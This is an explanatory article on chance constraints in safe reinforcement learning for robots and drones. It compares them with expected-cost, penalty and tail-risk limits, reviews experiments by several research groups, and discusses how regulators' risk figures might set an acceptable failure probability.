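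Combining a discount with Boole's inequality can make the guarantee very weak. Mestres and colleagues derive an upper bound on the risk of a policy that meets their discounted constraint. For a discount factor of 0.99 and a horizon of 500 steps, the bound is about 30 times δ, so a nominal limit of one per cent guarantees only that the true risk is below about 30 per cent. The true risk may be much lower, because the bound covers the worst case, in which all the failures come at the end. A user who needs the full guarantee can divide the per-step allowance by 30, which makes the policy more cautious.

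### Why the best policy may need memory or a coin toss

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can choose the best action from the current state alone. A joint chance constraint changes this because it counts each run as a failure at most once. Suppose a drone could save time by cutting through the safety margin around a pillar. The shortcut would turn a flight that has been safe so far into a failure, but it would not affect the constraint if the drone had already clipped another margin. The best action therefore depends on whether the run has already failed, even when the drone's position and velocity are the same.

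Schmid and colleagues solve this by adding one memory variable to the state. It starts at 1 if the first state is safe, changes to 0 at the first unsafe state and stays there. Its expected value at the end of a run is the probability that the whole run is safe. With this variable, the agent can again choose actions based on the current state and the time, and standard methods apply.

In one simulation, Schmid and colleagues compared the resulting exact policy with one based on Boole's inequality. Both kept the vehicle safe on 90 per cent of runs. The policy based on Boole's inequality was penalised for every step in the forbidden area, so it left as fast as possible after entering. The exact policy was penalised only once, so it then took the route through the area that minimised its objective. This lowered the average objective value from 7,580 to 7,260. The researchers call such behaviour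 "controversial" for many applications, and think the formulation best suits tasks in which violations after the first don't matter.

Cordiano and colleagues also add a variable that records how far the discount has reduced the reward. Their constraint has no discount, so as a run goes on, the remaining reward shrinks while a failure counts as much as before. The best policy may therefore become more cautious over time, and the agent needs a measure of how much time has passed.

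Choosing between policies at random can also raise the average reward without breaking the constraint. Suppose a drone has only two policies. The cautious one never fails and earns 50 points on average, and the bold one fails on four per cent of flights and earns 90. If at most one per cent of flights may fail, a drone that always uses the same policy must use the cautious one. But if it chooses the bold policy at random on a quarter of its flights, it fails on one per cent of flights overall and earns 60 points on average.

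Schmid and colleagues proved that the best policy never requires more than choosing at random between two deterministic policies at the start of the run and then keeping to that choice. Often one policy is enough. For example, a drone that can vary its distance from a pillar continuously can usually adjust its risk to exactly one per cent without randomising. Geibel and Wysotzki considered only deterministic policies, partly because they make the agent's behaviour easier to predict. This restriction may reduce the reward, but an operator may well prefer that to having a drone deliberately fly recklessly on a quarter of its flights.

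Cordiano and colleagues go further and state that a deterministic policy is always sufficient. Their algorithm sets a penalty for failure, raising it when the risk is above the limit and lowering it when the risk is below. The proof assumes that the risk converges as the penalty does. That assumption fails for the two drone policies. The bold policy is better at any penalty below 1,000 points and the cautious one at any penalty above, so the risk would keep jumping between four per cent and zero. In cases like this, the best policy still needs the coin toss.

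### Infinite horizons

A drone that patrols a warehouse indefinitely needs a risk bound that doesn't assume a final step. If every step carries at least some fixed risk of failure, however small, the drone is certain to fail eventually. Schmid and colleagues note that under mild assumptions the probability of staying safe forever is zero, which is one reason controllers with no fixed end point often use per-step constraints.

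Cordiano and colleagues show that a chance constraint can still hold over an infinite horizon if the risk falls fast enough. The probabilities of a first violation at each step must add up to no more than δ. If they are 0.005, 0.0025, 0.00125 and so on, each half the one before, the total never exceeds 0.01.

They give a condition under which this happens, called mean-square stability. Let ‖s‖ be the distance of a state from the target. The condition is that, under some policy, the average squared distance shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step:

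E‖sₜ‖² ≤ c bᵗ ‖s₀‖², with b below 1

Let a be the squared distance from the target to the nearest unsafe state. Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative and has an average of m reaches a or more with a probability of at most m/a. The probability of being unsafe at step t is therefore at most c bᵗ ‖s₀‖²/a. Adding these up over all steps gives c‖s₀‖²/(a(1 − b)), so the problem is feasible if

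c‖s₀‖² / (a(1 − b)) ≤ δ

Suppose c = 1, b = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, and the nearest unsafe state is two metres from the target, so a = 4. The condition then holds only if the agent starts within about six centimetres of the target. Many starting points further away may also be feasible, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary and both inequalities behind it are loose.

Mean-square stability also requires the disturbances to die away, either with time or as the agent approaches the target. A vent that blows forever does not meet this requirement. The usual alternative is to assume gusts have a maximum strength, so that a drone far enough from the shelves can always correct for them. Normally distributed gusts have no maximum, and if their spread stays constant, they leave some risk at every step.

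Cordiano and colleagues used bounded disturbances in their own test. A simulated vehicle had to pass an obstacle on its way to a target, with a permitted risk of 10 per cent. From one starting point, it hit the obstacle on 4.5 per cent of 200 runs. A rival controller that replanned at every step hit it on 17 per cent and had a higher cost. The learned policy stayed within the limit from 168 of 185 starting points around the obstacle. From six of the other 17, it failed on more than 20 per cent of runs, and from the worst, on about 71 per cent. The theory guarantees the limit for an exact solution, but the neural network only approximates one. The 200 runs also lasted just 30 steps each, so they test only the start of an infinite horizon.

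### Safety after learning and safety during learning

The constraint applies only to the finished policy, so safety during training needs a separate guarantee. Chen and colleagues prove that their algorithm meets the constraint on average over training. An average guarantee allows policies with a two per cent risk to alternate with policies that have no risk.

The bound that Mestres and colleagues prove holds from the start of training only if the first policy is safe. Otherwise, the violation shrinks towards the bound during training. The guarantee also needs a lot of data. Suppose the learner updates its policy 1,000 times, and the user wants 90 per cent confidence that sampling error never shifts the estimated risk by more than one percentage point. One of the paper's two conditions on sample size then requires about 212,000 runs before each update. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that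 their experiments did not meet these conditions, and that the robots were safer in practice than the theory could guarantee.

The chance constraint limits each policy's risk of failure, but not the total number of failures during training. If every policy has a one per cent risk and training takes 100,000 runs, the user should expect about 1,000 failures.

Wagener and colleagues prove separate safety guarantees for training and deployment. During training, a backup policy takes over whenever the learner proposes an action whose estimated risk exceeds that of the backup's action by more than a threshold. The backup needs to be safe only from the usual starting states, and it does not have to earn much reward. The learner receives a penalty for each takeover, so it learns to avoid them, and the user can remove the backup after training. With accurate estimates, the risk during training is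 at most the backup's risk plus the threshold divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, a threshold of 0.0001 adds at most one percentage point to the risk. After training, the risk may be higher by an amount that depends on how well the learner has solved its training problem.

Lew and colleagues set the strictest requirement, a joint constraint under which the probability of any violation, from the first exploratory movement to the end of the task, is at most δ. Their robot keeps a set of possible dynamics that, with high probability, contains the true dynamics throughout learning, and it follows only plans that are safe for everything in the set. A violation can then occur only if the set fails to contain the true dynamics, so they don't have to divide δ among an unknown number of steps. If the robot is too uncertain about a new payload to carry it to its destination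 safely, it first makes small movements to learn how the payload behaves.

This guarantee holds only if the disturbances are bounded and earlier data from similar systems are good enough to build the set of possible dynamics. The robot must also start in a region where a known controller can keep it safe whatever the payload is.

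## How chance constraints differ from expected costs, penalties and tail-risk limits

A chance constraint limits the probability that a run fails, regardless of how long or how badly it fails. Other safety requirements depend on duration or severity and can rank the same policies differently.

Suppose two policies each fly a drone for 1,000 steps per run. Policy A is unsafe for one step in 10 per cent of runs. Policy B is unsafe for 100 steps in a row in 0.1 per cent of runs. Over 10,000 runs, A fails in 1,000 runs and B fails in ten, but each spends a total of 1,000 steps in the failure set, an average of 0.1 per run. If the risk level is 0.01, only B meets the chance constraint.

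| Requirement | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint: at most 1% of runs contain an unsafe step | Fails (10%) | Meets (0.1%) |
| Expected cost: at most 0.1 unsafe steps per run on average | Meets (0.1) | Meets (0.1) |
| Quantile limit: at most 1% of runs contain more than ten unsafe steps | Meets (0%) | Meets (0.1%) |
| Conditional value at risk: the worst 1% of runs average at most one unsafe step | Meets (1) | Fails (10) |
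| Almost-sure limit: no run contains more than ten unsafe steps | Meets | Fails |
| Almost-sure safety: no run contains an unsafe step | Fails | Fails |

Which policy is safer depends on the harm. If entering the failure set means hitting a wall, A is worse because it has 100 times as many collisions. If it means flying too close to a furnace, B is worse because a tenth of a second may do no damage, while ten seconds ruins the motors.

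### Limits on the average cost

An expected-cost constraint limits the average total safety cost per run. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and each safe step has a cost of 0, the total is the number of unsafe steps, N, and the constraint is E[N] ≤ d, where the user sets the budget d.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a limit on expected cost as one of the most popular ways to state a safety requirement, because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward. If the learner discounts both equally, it can combine them into a single total and use ordinary learning methods. Lu and Yi (2026) write in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that when the dynamics are known, the problem can become a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently.

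An average cost can hide both frequent and severe failures. Chen and colleagues point out that every run can contain a violation as long as the total stays within the budget. With a budget of one unsafe step, a drone could breach its safety margin on every flight. Lu and Yi are more concerned about rare, severe events, such as overloads in a power system, which may hardly change the average.

A small enough budget does guarantee the chance constraint. The proof is short:

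1. Let F equal 1 if a run contains any unsafe step and 0 otherwise. The probability of failure is then E[F].
2. A failed run contains at least one unsafe step and a safe run contains none, so F ≤ N in every run.
3. The same must hold for the averages, so P(failure) = E[F] ≤ E[N].
4. If E[N] ≤ δ, it follows that P(failure) ≤ δ.

Researchers often use E[N] ≤ δ as a *surrogate*, an easier constraint that stands in for the original. It is the approximation based on Boole's inequality in another form, so it can reject a policy that meets the chance constraint. Policy B fails on 0.1 per cent of runs, a tenth of what the user allows. Its average of 0.1 unsafe steps is ten times the surrogate's limit of 0.01, so the surrogate wrongly rejects it. The size of the error follows from a simple identity:

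E[N] = P(failure) × (average number of unsafe steps in a failed run)

For A, the second factor is 1, so the surrogate is exact. For B, it is 100, so a user who accepted a one per cent risk would in effect be requiring B to fail on no more than one run in 10,000, which would probably reduce its reward. Ending every run at its first unsafe step would make the surrogate exact, but the learner would get no practice at recovering.

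### Penalties in the reward

A simpler approach is to drop the constraint and subtract points for unsafe behaviour. The result depends on what the penalty applies to. A penalty of 50 points for each unsafe step lowers the average score of both A and B by five points per run, so it gives the learner no reason to prefer either. A penalty of 50 points for each failed run lowers A's average by five points and B's by only 0.05.

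Geibel and Wysotzki gave a moral and a practical argument against penalties. In a chemical plant, the reward represents the plant's yield, and they thought it morally inappropriate for the same number to include a penalty for an explosion that might kill people. Their practical argument was that a large penalty will usually make the agent avoid error states, but the user does not know how much risk remains. Someone who will accept one explosion in 10,000 runs has no direct way to convert that risk into a penalty.

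A well-chosen penalty can produce the same policy as a limit on risk, and Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm supports this. It maximises ξ × reward − risk, gradually raising the weight ξ. They show that if the learner discounts reward and risk equally, this is equivalent to subtracting 1/ξ points from the reward whenever the agent enters an error state. In their grid test, the algorithm stopped at a weight of 0.64. Under equal discounting, that would equal a penalty of about 1.6 points, compared with the one point earned for reaching a goal.

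This answers the practical argument, because the user states a probability and the algorithm works out the penalty weight. It only partly answers the moral argument, because any risk level above zero still allows some danger in exchange for yield, and the final weight is the rate of that exchange. Still, people can judge "one explosion in 10,000 runs" more easily than a penalty of a certain number of points.

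Choosing a penalty by hand is difficult, partly because ending a run also affects the reward. Geibel and Wysotzki's grid had no explicit penalty for errors, but an agent that entered an error state lost its chance of reaching a goal. Ending a run early can also increase the total reward. If a drone loses one point for every step it spends in the air, it loses fewer points by crashing early, so the penalty for crashing has to be larger than the loss it avoids.

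Sometimes no fixed penalty gives the right policy. Suppose a drone must always fly the same route and may fail on at most one per cent of flights. It has three options:

- a cautious route that never fails and earns 50 points
- a middle route that fails on one per cent of flights and earns 55
- a bold route that fails on four per cent and earns 90

The middle route is the best one the constraint allows. But it beats the cautious route only if the penalty for failure is below 500 points, and it beats the bold route only if the penalty is above about 1,167. No penalty meets both conditions, so the learner will always choose the cautious route or the bold one. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note more generally that a fixed penalty weight is not guaranteed to solve the constrained problem, except in special cases such as convex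 problems.

Many algorithms therefore adjust the weight during training. In the method of Chen and colleagues, each failed run raises the weight on safety and each safe run lowers it slightly. With a five per cent limit, one failed run raises the weight as much as 19 safe runs lower it, so the weight settles only when about one run in 20 fails. A user would have had trouble guessing the final weight in advance for one navigation task, where the average weight under the same limit settled at about 20 or about 10, depending on how the algorithm estimated the effect of each policy change.

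### Limits on the worst runs

A *quantile constraint* requires the total cost of a run to stay within a budget with a stated probability. Lu and Yi write it as

P(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ

where C is the discounted total cost and d is the budget. They call this a chance constraint too. It is identical to the joint chance constraint if every unsafe step costs 1, the budget is zero and there is no discount.

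A larger budget allows short violations. With a budget of ten unsafe steps and a risk level of one per cent, both A and B pass. If the user lowers the risk level to 0.05 per cent, only A passes, because B exceeds the budget on 0.1 per cent of runs. The constraint still doesn't measure how far a run exceeds the budget, so B would get the same result if its failed runs contained 1,000 unsafe steps instead of 100.

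Discounting weakens this constraint too. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a budget of 0.01, a policy could be unsafe at step 500 on every run and still satisfy it.

Quantile constraints are harder to compute with than expected costs because they depend on the whole trajectory. Lu and Yi handle this by adding the remaining budget to the state. For each combination of state, remaining budget and time, they calculate the probability that the policy will exceed the budget. At the final step, this probability is 1 if the budget has run out and 0 otherwise. They then work backwards, calculating the probability at each earlier step as the average of the probabilities at the possible next states.

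When the dynamics are unknown, Lu and Yi replace that average with the worst one consistent with the data. They need only one set of possible dynamics for each state and action, so the same data can certify any number of policies without new runs for each. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples required grows in proportion to

|S| |A| × [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)]

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount factor and ε is the loss of reward the user will tolerate. The learned policy's reward must be within ε of that of the best policy whose risk is at least ρ below the limit. The first term is the usual amount of data needed to learn a good policy without a constraint. Halving ρ quadruples the second term, so certifying policies close to the limit takes a lot of data.

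Lu and Yi also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. Their result assumes a finite number of states, only a few possible outcomes for each action, and a solver for the planning problem, which may take an impractical amount of computing. The learner must also be able to sample any action in any state. This is possible in a simulator but unsafe with a real drone, which would repeatedly have to start at full speed a few centimetres from a pillar.

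*Conditional value at risk* accounts for severity by averaging the total cost over the worst runs. For A, every run in the worst one per cent contains one unsafe step, so the value is 1. For B, ten of the worst 100 runs out of 10,000 have 100 unsafe steps and the other 90 have none, so the value is 10. By this measure, B is ten times worse than A, the opposite of the chance constraint's ranking. The result depends on the fraction of runs averaged. The two policies are equal over the worst ten per cent, and B is 100 times worse over the worst 0.1 per cent.

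This measure suits harms that grow with exposure, such as overheating. It can also guarantee a chance constraint if the user applies it to the depth of the worst violation instead of the number of unsafe steps. Let G be the deepest the drone goes into the failure set during a run, with a negative value if it never enters. If G averages zero or less over the worst one per cent of runs, then no more than one per cent of runs can fail. If more failed, G would be positive in all of the worst one per cent, so its average would be positive too.

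This surrogate is stricter on deeper failures but, unlike the one based on counting steps, not on longer ones. Suppose that in the ten worst of 1,000 flights, the drone stays 1 cm clear of the failure set nine times and enters it by 9 cm once. The average over those ten flights is zero, so the policy passes. If the drone had entered by 20 cm, the policy would have been rejected, although it would still have failed on only one flight in 1,000.

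Some methods limit the variance of the total reward instead, which the survey of constraint formulations describes as particularly useful in finance. Variance is a poor guide to physical danger, because a policy that always crashes is very predictable. Geibel and Wysotzki found that heading for the error states as fast as possible produced no higher variance than heading for the goals as fast as possible. Planning for the worst possible outcome would not have helped on their grid either, because that outcome was the same for every policy.

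### Requirements that allow no risk

An *almost-sure constraint* must hold with probability 1. The survey describes versions that limit either the total cost of a run or the cost of each step. It associates the per-step versions with planetary exploration and medical treatment, where the agent may have to be safe even while it learns. The limit can also change over time, as a speed limit does along a road.

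Recording the remaining budget turns a limit on the total into a limit on each step, as with the electric car's battery. With a budget of ten unsafe steps, A always passes, but B fails and would still fail if it exceeded the budget in only one run in a billion.

With δ = 0, the chance constraint and the surrogate coincide, and over a finite horizon both amount to almost-sure safety.

An almost-sure guarantee is only as reliable as the assumed limit on disturbances. If an engineer assumes that gusts never exceed five metres a second, the guarantee does not cover a gust of six. If gusts have no maximum, there may be no policy that meets the requirement, and the user then has to state an acceptable risk.

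### The trade-off between reward and safety

To bound the reward that a learner loses by using the surrogate, Chen and colleagues place the chance constraint between two expected-cost constraints. For a run of T + 1 steps:

E[N] ≤ δ implies P(failure) ≤ δ, which implies E[N] ≤ δ(T + 1)

The second implication holds because a failed run contains at most T + 1 unsafe steps. For a flight of 1,000 steps with a risk level of 0.01, the strict budget is 0.01 unsafe steps on average and the loose one is ten. The best reward under the chance constraint must lie between the best rewards under these two budgets. Chen and colleagues use this to prove that

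R_s ≤ R ≤ R_s + λδT/(T + 1)

where R_s is the best reward under the surrogate and R is the best under the chance constraint. The number λ is the rate at which reward rises when the user begins to relax the surrogate. Suppose that letting the drone spend a further 0.1 per cent of its time in the failure set would initially add two points per run. Then λ is 2,000, and the exact constraint can add at most about 20 points. The proof requires a class of policies flexible enough to include every possible one, which ensures that each further relaxation gains no more than the one before.

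The bound gives the largest possible gain. The actual gain may be smaller, and it is zero if every failure lasts one step, as with policy A, because the surrogate is then exact.

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated agent that had 20 steps to cross a square map with five obstacles. They trained policies with a range of fixed weights on safety, measured as either the probability of a safe run or the number of safe steps, and tested each policy on 500 runs. For the same share of safe runs, policies trained on the probability generally earned more reward. The same was true in a 100-step task with one obstacle and a simpler type of policy.

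They also trained a simulated lunar lander to keep its speed below 0.9 units throughout its descent. On average, 84.3 per cent of runs were safe without any safety term, 89.3 per cent with a reward for each safe step, and 93.7 per cent with a term for the probability that the whole run was safe. This is weaker evidence than the map tests, which compare policies across many weights. Here both safety terms had a weight of 150, but a weight on single steps is not equivalent to the same weight on whole runs, so a larger weight on safe steps might have closed the gap.

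The exact constraint is also harder to learn from. To improve a policy, the learner has to estimate how small changes to it would affect the probability of a safe run. In the simplest estimate that Chen and colleagues derive, only completely safe runs contribute. They improve on this by estimating, after each action, the probability that the rest of the run will be safe, so actions before the first violation in an unsafe run also provide information. In the map task, this made learning faster and less erratic.

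Chen and Paternain found that estimates of this kind were still too noisy for long runs, and proposed a compromise that rewards the learner for each entirely safe window of consecutive steps. Using one-step windows gives the expected count, while using a window as long as the run gives the chance constraint. They prove that, for any window length, keeping the average number of unsafe windows at or below δ guarantees the chance constraint.

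However, an intermediate window can make this surrogate stricter, because one unsafe step in the middle of a run makes every window that contains it unsafe. With 50-step windows, policy A averages about five unsafe windows, compared with 0.1 unsafe steps. Chen and Paternain's algorithm avoids this because it adjusts the weight on safety according to whether whole runs are safe, and uses the windows only as a training signal. They tested it on six simulated tasks, in which a ball or a car had to follow an avenue, move in a circle or reach targets, and report a better balance of reward and safety than with either extreme of window length. The result depends on the window length, which the user has to choose.

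### Tests on a humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues trained their humanoid to walk, crawl and squat, each with a risk level of 0.1. Their drone learned to fly to a target that moved every five seconds, with a risk level of 0.05. Some of the obstacles in its arena moved at random, and others headed straight for the drone. Each policy trained for about 520 to 790 million steps across thousands of simulated robots.

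Their method doesn't require the user to choose a penalty. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy through a series of small updates. Before each update, the learner estimates its effect on safety. If the update would exceed the limit, the learner replaces it with the closest one that wouldn't. An update can use up only a fraction of the remaining safety margin, and if the policy already breaks the constraint, the update has to reduce the violation.

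Mestres and colleagues think the direct probability constraint may have stalled learning because its signal was sparse. Simple arithmetic supports this explanation. If a robot has an independent one per cent chance of being unsafe at each of 500 steps, only about one run in 150 stays safe throughout. Reducing the chance to 0.9 per cent lowers the average number of unsafe steps per run from 5 to 4.5, but about 99 per cent of runs are still unsafe. A learner that is told only whether each run was safe therefore needs far more runs to detect the improvement than one that counts unsafe steps.

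In the surrogate they used instead, each unsafe step adds 0.9998 to the humanoid's total, each safe step subtracts up to 0.0002, and the average total must not exceed zero. Without discounting, this allows at most 0.1 unsafe steps per run on average, so a single unsafe step uses up the allowance of ten runs, and one second in the failure set uses up the allowance of 500. Safe steps subtract less near the boundary and nothing on it, which encourages the robot to keep its distance. For the drone, they also subtract less if it is on course to come close to an obstacle within half a second.

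Mestres and colleagues mainly compared the constrained method with ordinary PPO, training each five times. Their main measure was the share of runs with at least one violation. They plot this share during training and describe the differences, but don't give final percentages. When walking, the constrained humanoid had substantially fewer violations than the one trained with PPO and eventually earned a similar reward. When squatting and crawling, it stayed within the height limits that the PPO policies broke.

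For squatting, they also tested three other ways of making PPO or a similar method safer:

| Method | How it handles safety | Result compared with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | Limits an expected cost and the size of each policy change | Less safe and lower reward |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts the weight on an expected cost during training | Less safe, very similar reward |
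| PPO with a fixed penalty | Subtracts points for unsafe behaviour | Similar safety and reward, if the penalty was well chosen |

The last row supports the argument, made in reply to Geibel and Wysotzki, that a good penalty can work. But Mestres and colleagues add that the right penalty varied greatly between tasks and that they knew no way to choose it in advance. In the drone test, for example, the PPO policy was penalized for entering a safety margin, for being about to enter one and for colliding, but it still gave up safety for a higher reward. Larger penalties made training unstable, though the researchers accept that more careful tuning might have helped. The constrained drone kept its violation rate low throughout training and earned a comparable reward.

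These experiments compare learning algorithms more than types of safety requirement, because the new method also limited an expected cost. They do not show how much more reward the exact chance constraint would have allowed. The policies then ran on a real humanoid and drone without further training. The drone avoided obstacles, including two approaching it. These hardware tests were demonstrations and did not measure a failure rate.

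Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments departed from their theory in several ways besides using too few runs for each update. The updates were larger than the theory allows. The safety estimates had systematic errors of unknown size and came from segments of 24 or 32 steps, at most about two-thirds of a second, rather than whole runs. The height limit for crawling also tightened from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training, which the analysis does not directly cover.

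Discounting creates a more serious gap. For the humanoid, the upper bound on the probability of a violation is about 30 times the risk level, or about 300 per cent. For the drone, whose runs contain 1,000 steps, it is over 11,000 per cent. A bound above 100 per cent guarantees nothing, so the evidence that the policies are safe comes from the violation rates measured in simulation.

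## Choosing an acceptable risk level and testing whether it is met

Risk levels of 0.1 for the humanoid and 0.05 for the drone were reasonable for experiments, but few companies would run a delivery service that fails on one flight in 20. To set δ for a real machine, a user needs a reason for the figure and a way to test whether a policy meets it, and both depend on the unit of risk.

### Risk per run, per hour and per lifetime

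A joint chance constraint limits the risk per run but not the number of runs. Small risks add up over runs as they do over the steps of one run, so with a risk of 0.0001 per run, a million runs will lead to about 100 failures on average. Suppose a drone makes 20-second flights back to back for eight hours a day, with an independent risk of 0.0001 per flight:

| Exposure | Flights | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
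|---|---|---|---|
| One flight | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| One hour | 180 | 0.018 | 1.8% |
| One day | 1,440 | 0.14 | 13% |
| One year | 525,600 | 53 | almost 100% |
| One year, 100 drones | 52.6 million | 5,256 | almost 100% |

A company that would accept one crash a year from all 100 drones would need a δ of about one in 53 million.

Nuclear regulators face the same problem, because a serious accident could happen at any reactor in a country. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), suggested in the 1988 edition of *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) that one considerable accident in 10,000 years across a whole programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable. With 20 reactors, each reactor's share would be a risk of about 1 in 200,000 a year.

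The choice of unit can also favour one pattern of use over another. If nearly all of a drone's crashes happen on landing, an hourly limit allows a drone that lands once an hour 180 times as much risk per landing as one that lands 180 times an hour. Vertical, a helicopter magazine, notes that people quote aviation accidents per flight, per departure or per flight hour, and argues that time relates best to our lives. The Open University mentions risk per year and per 70-year lifetime as alternatives. A risk of one in a million a year adds up to about 1 in 14,000 over 70 years.

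### Comparison with risks people already run

One way to choose δ is to look at the risks people already accept. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that large groups of workers ordinarily accepted, except for fishermen. Some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, also faced more. HSE therefore made 1 in 1,000 the limit for workers. It reasoned that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower and chose 1 in 10,000, which was also the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It thought further spending on safety was unreasonable once the risk fell below 1 in 1,000,000, about the risk of being electrocuted at home.

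These are risks of death, whereas δ is the risk of entering the failure set, so the user has to convert between them. Suppose 100,000 flights a year pass close to one warehouse worker, and one crash in 10,000 would kill that worker. The yearly risk of death is then 100,000 × δ × 1/10,000, or 10δ. To keep that risk within 1 in 1,000, the user can set δ no higher than 0.0001. For a member of the public with the same exposure, the limit of 1 in 10,000 requires a δ of at most 0.00001.

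The objection to such comparisons is that people may run a risk without approving of it. Someone may drive to work only because there is no bus. HSE itself warns that people don't all view equal risks from different hazards the same way, and that they want the risks others impose on them to be far lower than those they choose. Risks also add up, so a person who lived near 100 plants, each with a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, would face a total risk of about 1 in 100 a year, the figure HSE gives for five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend.

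### Costs and benefits

Alternatively, the user can raise δ until the extra reward no longer outweighs the extra harm. Suppose each crash costs £1,000, so raising δ by 0.001 costs £1 per flight on average. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.002 is worthwhile if faster routes then save £2 per flight. If the next 0.001 saves only 50p, the user should stop at 0.002. British safety law requires a similar judgement from employers, who must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", taking into account the benefits of the activity and the cost of further precautions.

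But a user who can express the harm of a failure in units of reward could subtract it from the reward as a penalty, and would have little need for a chance constraint.

Adding up costs and benefits also hides how they are distributed. In HSE's example, a dam endangers the people nearby while others further away share the benefits. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* accepts that society must balance safety against benefits, but adds that society may also want to control risks it considers unfair. Discounting future harm raises a similar problem. At a rate of three per cent a year, a death in 100 years' time would count as about a twentieth of a death today. HSE reports that the nuclear industry and its regulators have regarded such discounting as inappropriate.

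### Official limits

A user can also adopt a regulator's figure. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives limits for the systems of large aeroplanes in the United States. The limits apply separately to each *failure condition*, such as the loss of a particular function, and are stricter for conditions with worse consequences.

| Regulator | What the limit covers | Largest risk |
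|---|---|---|
| HSE | Death of a worker, any industry | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| HSE | Death of a member of the public, any large plant | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| HSE | The same, for a new nuclear power station | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| FAA | Major failure condition (possible injuries) | about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |
| FAA | Hazardous failure condition (serious or fatal injuries to a few people) | about 1 in 10 million per flight hour |
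| FAA | Catastrophic failure condition (two or more deaths) | about 1 in a billion per flight hour |

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour dates from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused ten per cent of them. They therefore set a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all systems together. Analysing every hazard to check that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, one per billion flight hours.

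The main objection to borrowing the figure also comes from this history, because nobody knows how many failure conditions a drone with a learned policy has. The FAA says its figures are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A chance constraint has no such rule, so a policy could meet it even if one wrong output from a neural network could crash the drone.

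Official limits also differ. A table in Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists limits from 1 in 1,000 a year, the Canadian Dam Association's figure for dam failure, to 1 in a million, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figure for nuclear facilities. The Netherlands allows existing facilities ten times the risk of new ones.

A tolerability limit also changes its meaning when it is used as δ in a chance constraint. HSE's limits are the highest risks that anyone should tolerate, and the duty to reduce risk further still applies below them. A chance constraint includes no such requirement, so training will push the risk up to δ whenever that earns more reward. A user who wants the risk as low as practicable therefore needs a δ well below the official maximum.

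### Consent and collective deliberation

HSE argues that the people who bear a risk should make the final judgement about it, with the best available technical advice. It also distinguishes *tolerating* a risk, which means putting up with it for some benefit while expecting someone to keep it under review and reduce it where possible, from *accepting* it, which means being content to leave it much as it is.

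Consent is hard to obtain in practice. Workers may agree to a risk in return for pay, but those with no other job offer have little choice. A company can't ask every passer-by, and if each had a veto, no drone could fly over a street. HSE proposes deciding through public discussion and representative institutions, which is workable but allows a majority to impose a risk on the few who live under the flight path.

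Public discussion changed HSE's figures. In 1986 the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. HSE did so in 1988 and published the comments it received. The inquiry into a new station at Hinkley Point then proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for the public, which HSE adopted for new nuclear stations but not for industry in general. The inquiry also proposed an average of 1 in 5,000 for workers. HSE rejected this as a regulatory standard because the average depended entirely on which workers a plant counted. A plant could have lowered it without making anyone safer by including staff who never worked with radiation.

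Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues likewise assign the choice to society in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They propose that developers of safety-critical AI systems supply a mathematical model of the system's effects on the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification. They define the specification as encoding "societal risk criteria", ideally determined by collective deliberation. Developers would have to state every assumption behind their guarantee, and regulators and the public could then challenge those assumptions. The paper focuses on the technical problems and does not specify what form the deliberation should take.

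Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could express its decision as a *societal risk curve*, which sets the permitted yearly frequency of accidents of each size. A single δ gives only one point on such a curve. A drone's user could approximate more points with several failure sets, for example by allowing a near miss on one flight in 100, a collision with a shelf on one in 10,000, and a collision with a person on one in 10 million.

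### Risk and confidence

Once the user has chosen δ, someone has to check that the policy meets it. Suppose a tester reports with 95 per cent confidence that a drone fails on at most one per cent of flights. The risk level here is one per cent of flights. The test has a *confidence level* of 95 per cent, which means that if the drone's true risk were above one per cent, the test would pass it at most one time in 20.

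The notation makes the risk level and the confidence easy to confuse. Prashant and Easwaran, who use sampled runs to find upper and lower bounds on a policy's risk, write ε for the risk and δ for the confidence. A δ of 0.95 therefore means strong evidence, but if it were misread as the risk level of a chance constraint, it would allow 95 per cent of runs to fail.

The number of runs a test needs follows from a short calculation:

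1. If the true risk is above δ, the chance that one run is safe is less than 1 − δ.
2. The chance that n independent runs are all safe is then less than (1 − δ)ⁿ.
3. For 95 per cent confidence, this must be no more than 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − δ).

| Risk level δ | Safe runs for 95% confidence | Safe runs for 99% confidence | Flying time for 95%, at 20 seconds a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 1.7 hours |
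| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 17 hours |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 7 days |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | 1.9 years |

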